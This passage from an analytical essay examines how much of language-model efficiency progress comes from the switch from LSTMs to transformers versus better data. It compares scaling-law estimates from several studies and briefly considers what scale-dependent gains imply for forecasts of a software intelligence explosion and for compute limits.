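Whitfill's note is about the overall rate of progress and does not discuss the transformer. We can infer fairly directly that the same problem affects the transformer's gain, because Ho and colleagues use similar fitted exponents to convert the transformer's lower loss into compute. In the earlier shortcut for the March estimates, raising only the data exponent from 0.029 to 0.37 reduces the gain from about 9 to about 2. A proper correction would require a new fit, which would probably change the 5% as well.

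An exponent that is too small inflates both the transformer's gain and the total gain. It distorts the transformer's one-fifth share less, because the share is a ratio of logarithms and much of the error cancels. Selection could also distort the 5% figure. If the strongest laboratories adopted transformers first, the 5% would include the effects of their other advantages, such as cleaner data or better tuning.

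Ho and colleagues had noticed their low exponents and explained them differently. Most of their models used amounts of compute at which the curves of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes, even though the two curves have very different compute exponents, about 0.05 and 0.3. It is therefore hard to tell a low exponent from a high one with this data. If this is right, the low exponents need not be a sign of selection, but they are still a poor basis for estimating the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the two curves diverge.

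The missing irreducible loss may matter more than Ho and colleagues allow. Their exponents describe the total loss, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe only the loss above the irreducible level. If the data term makes up a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 for that term looks like an exponent of 0.037 for the total, even without selection. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because of a check in which they restored the irreducible loss. But the irreducible loss in that check was near zero, which is implausible for human text, so the check mostly confirms that the data can't determine the irreducible loss.

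Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 paper, responded in a newsletter for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho agreed that the assumption of equal algorithms across laboratories is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that training efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods of estimating it give similar results. This agreement is only moderately reassuring because, as Ho also says, the methods share many weaknesses.

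The newsletter gives the 2024 result as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. This range matches the December paper's overall interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which is much wider than March's 5 to 14 months. At a factor of 1.5 a year, nine years of progress multiply to about 38, and a 9.6-fold gain would be 62% of that on the logarithmic scale, but at a factor of 64 a year it would be only 6%.

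## Training both architectures side by side, 2025 to 2026

Ho and colleagues had recommended experiments to measure individual innovations. In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published such experiments. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the training budget. In a later revision of the paper, they estimate that moving from an LSTM to an early transformer cuts the training compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets. This change accounts for 72% of all the algorithmic progress they count, compared with 20% to 23% in the 2024 estimates. The 352 and 72% figures are both extrapolated a long way from very small models.

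### The experiment

Training new models removes several doubts about the 2024 dataset. Every model learned from C4, a collection of web pages, and used the same tokenizer, so neither cleaner text nor smaller tokens could favour the transformers. The transformers had between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and a single recurrent layer each. Gundlach and colleagues built both modern transformers and early ones, in which they reversed four refinements that became common after 2017.

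A fair comparison needs both architectures to be well tuned. The most delicate setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, worked out how the best rate changes with size, and used that relationship in the full runs. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each architecture reached at each amount of compute. With the irreducible loss set at 1.9 nats, the curves are

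$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{modern}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The early transformer's curve is close to the modern one, with a coefficient of 74.9 and an exponent of 0.089.

The modern transformer's compute gain over the LSTM is 7.9-fold at 3.4 nats above the irreducible loss and 29-fold at 2.5 nats above it. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the gain is about 77-fold. The first two figures compare models that predict text poorly, with total losses of 5.3 and 4.4 nats, or perplexities of about 200 and 80.

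### Why the gain grows with compute

Because the exponents differ, the gain depends on scale, as it did in Droppo and Elibol's speech models. For a modern transformer that uses compute $C$, it is

$$\text{gain}(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\; C^{\,0.39}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, compared with 1.5 for speech. The two curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM is more efficient. The gain rises about fifteenfold between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate, which assumes equal exponents, barely changes.

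When a gain depends on scale, "the gain at 10²² FLOP" can mean either how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, or how much less a transformer would need to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP. The table gives both. Its values are calculated from the rounded coefficients, which reproduce the published gains only roughly (6.8 and 25 instead of 7.9 and 29).

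| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if this is the transformer's budget | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | 4 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | 49 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 | 365 |

The two readings differ tenfold in the last row because they compare models of different quality. A transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 2.7 nats, while an LSTM trained with the same compute would reach about 3.2.

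### The factor of 352 and the share of 72%

The last row uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP because Gundlach and colleagues take that as the training compute of 2023. At that scale they divide the total gain into three factors:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360.$$

The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer that follows Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The factor of 3.7 comes from switching to the Chinchilla rule, and it was calculated from published scaling laws instead of measured. The factor of 2.6 covers improvements that help about equally at every scale. On a logarithmic scale, 352 accounts for 72% of 3,360.

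The 352 is close to the 365 in the table only by coincidence. The 352 includes the penalty for following the older rule. Without that penalty, the early transformer's gain is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. The fitted curves give a gain of about 1,400 at the transformer's compute budget and about 230 at the LSTM's. The published factor therefore appears to use the transformer's budget, although the paper's formal definition of the gain uses the older method's budget.

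The 72% also depends on what the total includes. The total of 3,360 excludes better training text and better tokenizers, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite rough gains of 3 times and 1.6 times from other research. Including both would lower the transformer's share to about 61%. Using Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 instead gives 59%. Both shares are well over twice the 2024 estimate.

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, twice the revised figure, but its gain at a loss of 5.3 nats was 6.3, lower than the revised 7.9. Refitting raised the advantage within the measured range but halved the extrapolated total, which suggests that the small models do not firmly determine the large-scale result.

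The 77-fold gain extrapolated for 2017 is eight to eleven times as large as Ho and colleagues' estimates. This disagreement is easy to miss because Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly attribute Hernandez and Brown's roughly 60-fold translation result to Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that compute, the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8 nats, so even the 29-fold gain at 4.4 nats seems to require extending the LSTM's curve beyond its data. The factor of 352 requires extending it to 352 times 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM's compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale that Ho and colleagues assumed, the curves would give the modern transformer a gain of about 47,000 times, more than double the 2024 total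 for all algorithmic progress.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the exponents. When they changed the difference by 25% in each direction and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent but not the coefficient, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test also shifts the curve where there are measurements, so the first is more sensible, but even the first gives a 74-fold range. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for most of the progress.

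A change of 25% amounts to less than 0.007 in the exponent. The statistical error of the fit is at most 0.001, but it only measures how well a straight line on a logarithmic plot fits these particular runs. Other researchers' exponents for transformers range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending partly on the text and tokenizer. There are very few LSTM exponents to compare with. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling, and that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well.

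The measured exponent also might not hold for much wider LSTMs. In the largest one tested, about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters form a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and only about 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. Most of the arithmetic therefore goes into scoring possible next tokens, and the exponent partly describes that step. In a much wider network, most of the arithmetic would go into the recurrent layer, because its size grows with the square of the width.

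The transformers also gained layers as they grew, while the LSTMs only became wider. Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs were worse at every size they tested. This is good evidence that a single layer works better in small LSTMs. But GNMT already had eight recurrent layers in its encoder, and nobody training an LSTM with 10²² FLOP would have used only one.

The passages were only 128 tokens long. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) credits the transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts, citing Kaplan and colleagues. If that is right, short passages may understate the transformer's advantage. However, the LSTM was also at a disadvantage, because its parameter updates during training took account of only 32 tokens at a time. This is a standard shortcut for recurrent networks, but it makes it hard for them to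 learn what to remember for longer.

### Modernised recurrent networks

The best test so far suggests that newer recurrent networks don't have the same weak scaling, which would mean that recurrence itself isn't the cause. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that has a much larger memory and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This range includes the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

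At equal compute, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the scaling exponents were almost the same, 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. Beck and colleagues fitted the loss without subtracting an irreducible part, so these exponents can't be compared directly with 0.067 and 0.093. But the two curves are nearly parallel, with no sign of a gap widening as quickly as the old LSTM's did.

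Part of xLSTM's advantage comes from the long passages used in the main comparison, which were 8,192 tokens each. Beck and colleagues counted operations exactly instead of using $6ND$, so the transformer's total included attention, which takes a lot of compute at that length. xLSTM could therefore have more parameters for the same compute. Its lead grew with longer passages and would presumably shrink on short ones. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company whose code they used to train xLSTM, and they compared it only with a standard transformer, not with newer designs that use less compute.

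Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *ParaRNN*, stayed closer to the original LSTM. They treated all the steps of a recurrent network as one system of equations and solved it by repeated approximation, so the steps no longer had to run in order. This made the recurrent computation up to 665 times faster and let them train simplified versions of the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, with 7 billion parameters. The perplexities were comparable to those of transformers of similar size, which shows that a classical design can remain competitive at a size its users could not reach in 2017. However, the method does extra arithmetic to save time, so the result does not establish that these networks use compute as efficiently as transformers.

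Small memories may have held the old networks back. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, found that memory size limits how well traditional nonlinear recurrent networks model language. They stored the memory as a matrix instead of the usual list of numbers, and got strong results from models that mix such layers with attention.

The widening gap is therefore probably specific to the LSTM of 2017, not common to all recurrent networks. The transformer's saving over earlier models is just as large, since xLSTM didn't exist in 2017, but it is harder to credit to attention alone. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers use, so earlier recurrent networks may have fallen behind partly because they lacked other parts of the transformer's design.

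### A few big changes, or better data

The dependence on scale matters for forecasts because it changes the meaning of past progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, considers a hypothetical in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that range, a comparison with the LSTM would show another tenfold of algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues quantify this effect. They find that the efficiency of one sequence of ever larger transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer.

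Their other experiments support the view that few changes mattered much. The separately measured gains from the refinements that distinguish the modern transformer from the early one multiply to about 3.5x, but the refinements together gave a gain of only 1.33x.

The rival explanation is better data. Beren Millidge argued for this explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Anson Ho discussed it in the Epoch AI newsletter. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Training a small model on the output of a larger one can also save a great deal of compute, if the compute used for the larger model isn't counted. The loss-based experiments could hardly have detected gains from better data, because every model trained on the same text.

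Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested data and models separately. They combined a representative model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. These multiply to 44, but the yearly gain they report from changing both at once, a factor of 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. The two gains evidently overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

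This result is consistent with the transformer accounting for a large share of the gain, because the earliest recipe compared, GPT-2, is already a transformer rather than an LSTM. The comparison also stops at a scale where some model improvements may not yet help, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can make use of mediocre text. Their result is the more direct evidence for the years since 2019, but most of the measured gain since 2012 could still come from the switch to the transformer.

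Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but neither is fully convincing. The Epoch AI essay calls the extrapolation in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper heroic. It also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

### Could software improve quickly without more compute?

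Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms so fast that capabilities surge without more hardware. Estimates of its likelihood use the past rate of algorithmic progress as evidence of what research effort can achieve. If much of that progress came from training the same architecture with more compute, these estimates overstate the effect of research. Ho therefore considers such an explosion less likely, though still possible.

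J. Tillman estimated the size of the correction in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Using the first version of the experimental paper, Tillman compared the total efficiency gain up to 2025 along the historical rise in compute (21,400-fold) with the gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (155-fold). Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower pace comes almost entirely from the transformer, so the doubling time would be far longer without another invention of that size.

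The same finding can also support the opposite forecast. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, the record at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to what automated researchers might discover with budgets millions of times larger. Tillman regards the net effect as uncertain, but the consequence for regulation is clearer. A legal limit on the size of training runs would become less effective more slowly than the usual estimates imply, because the most valuable improvements would help less below the limit.

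If data drove the progress, the limit on software-only acceleration is weaker. Patel and Han relay an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping what works. Collecting new data from the world is slower. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this obstacle would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.
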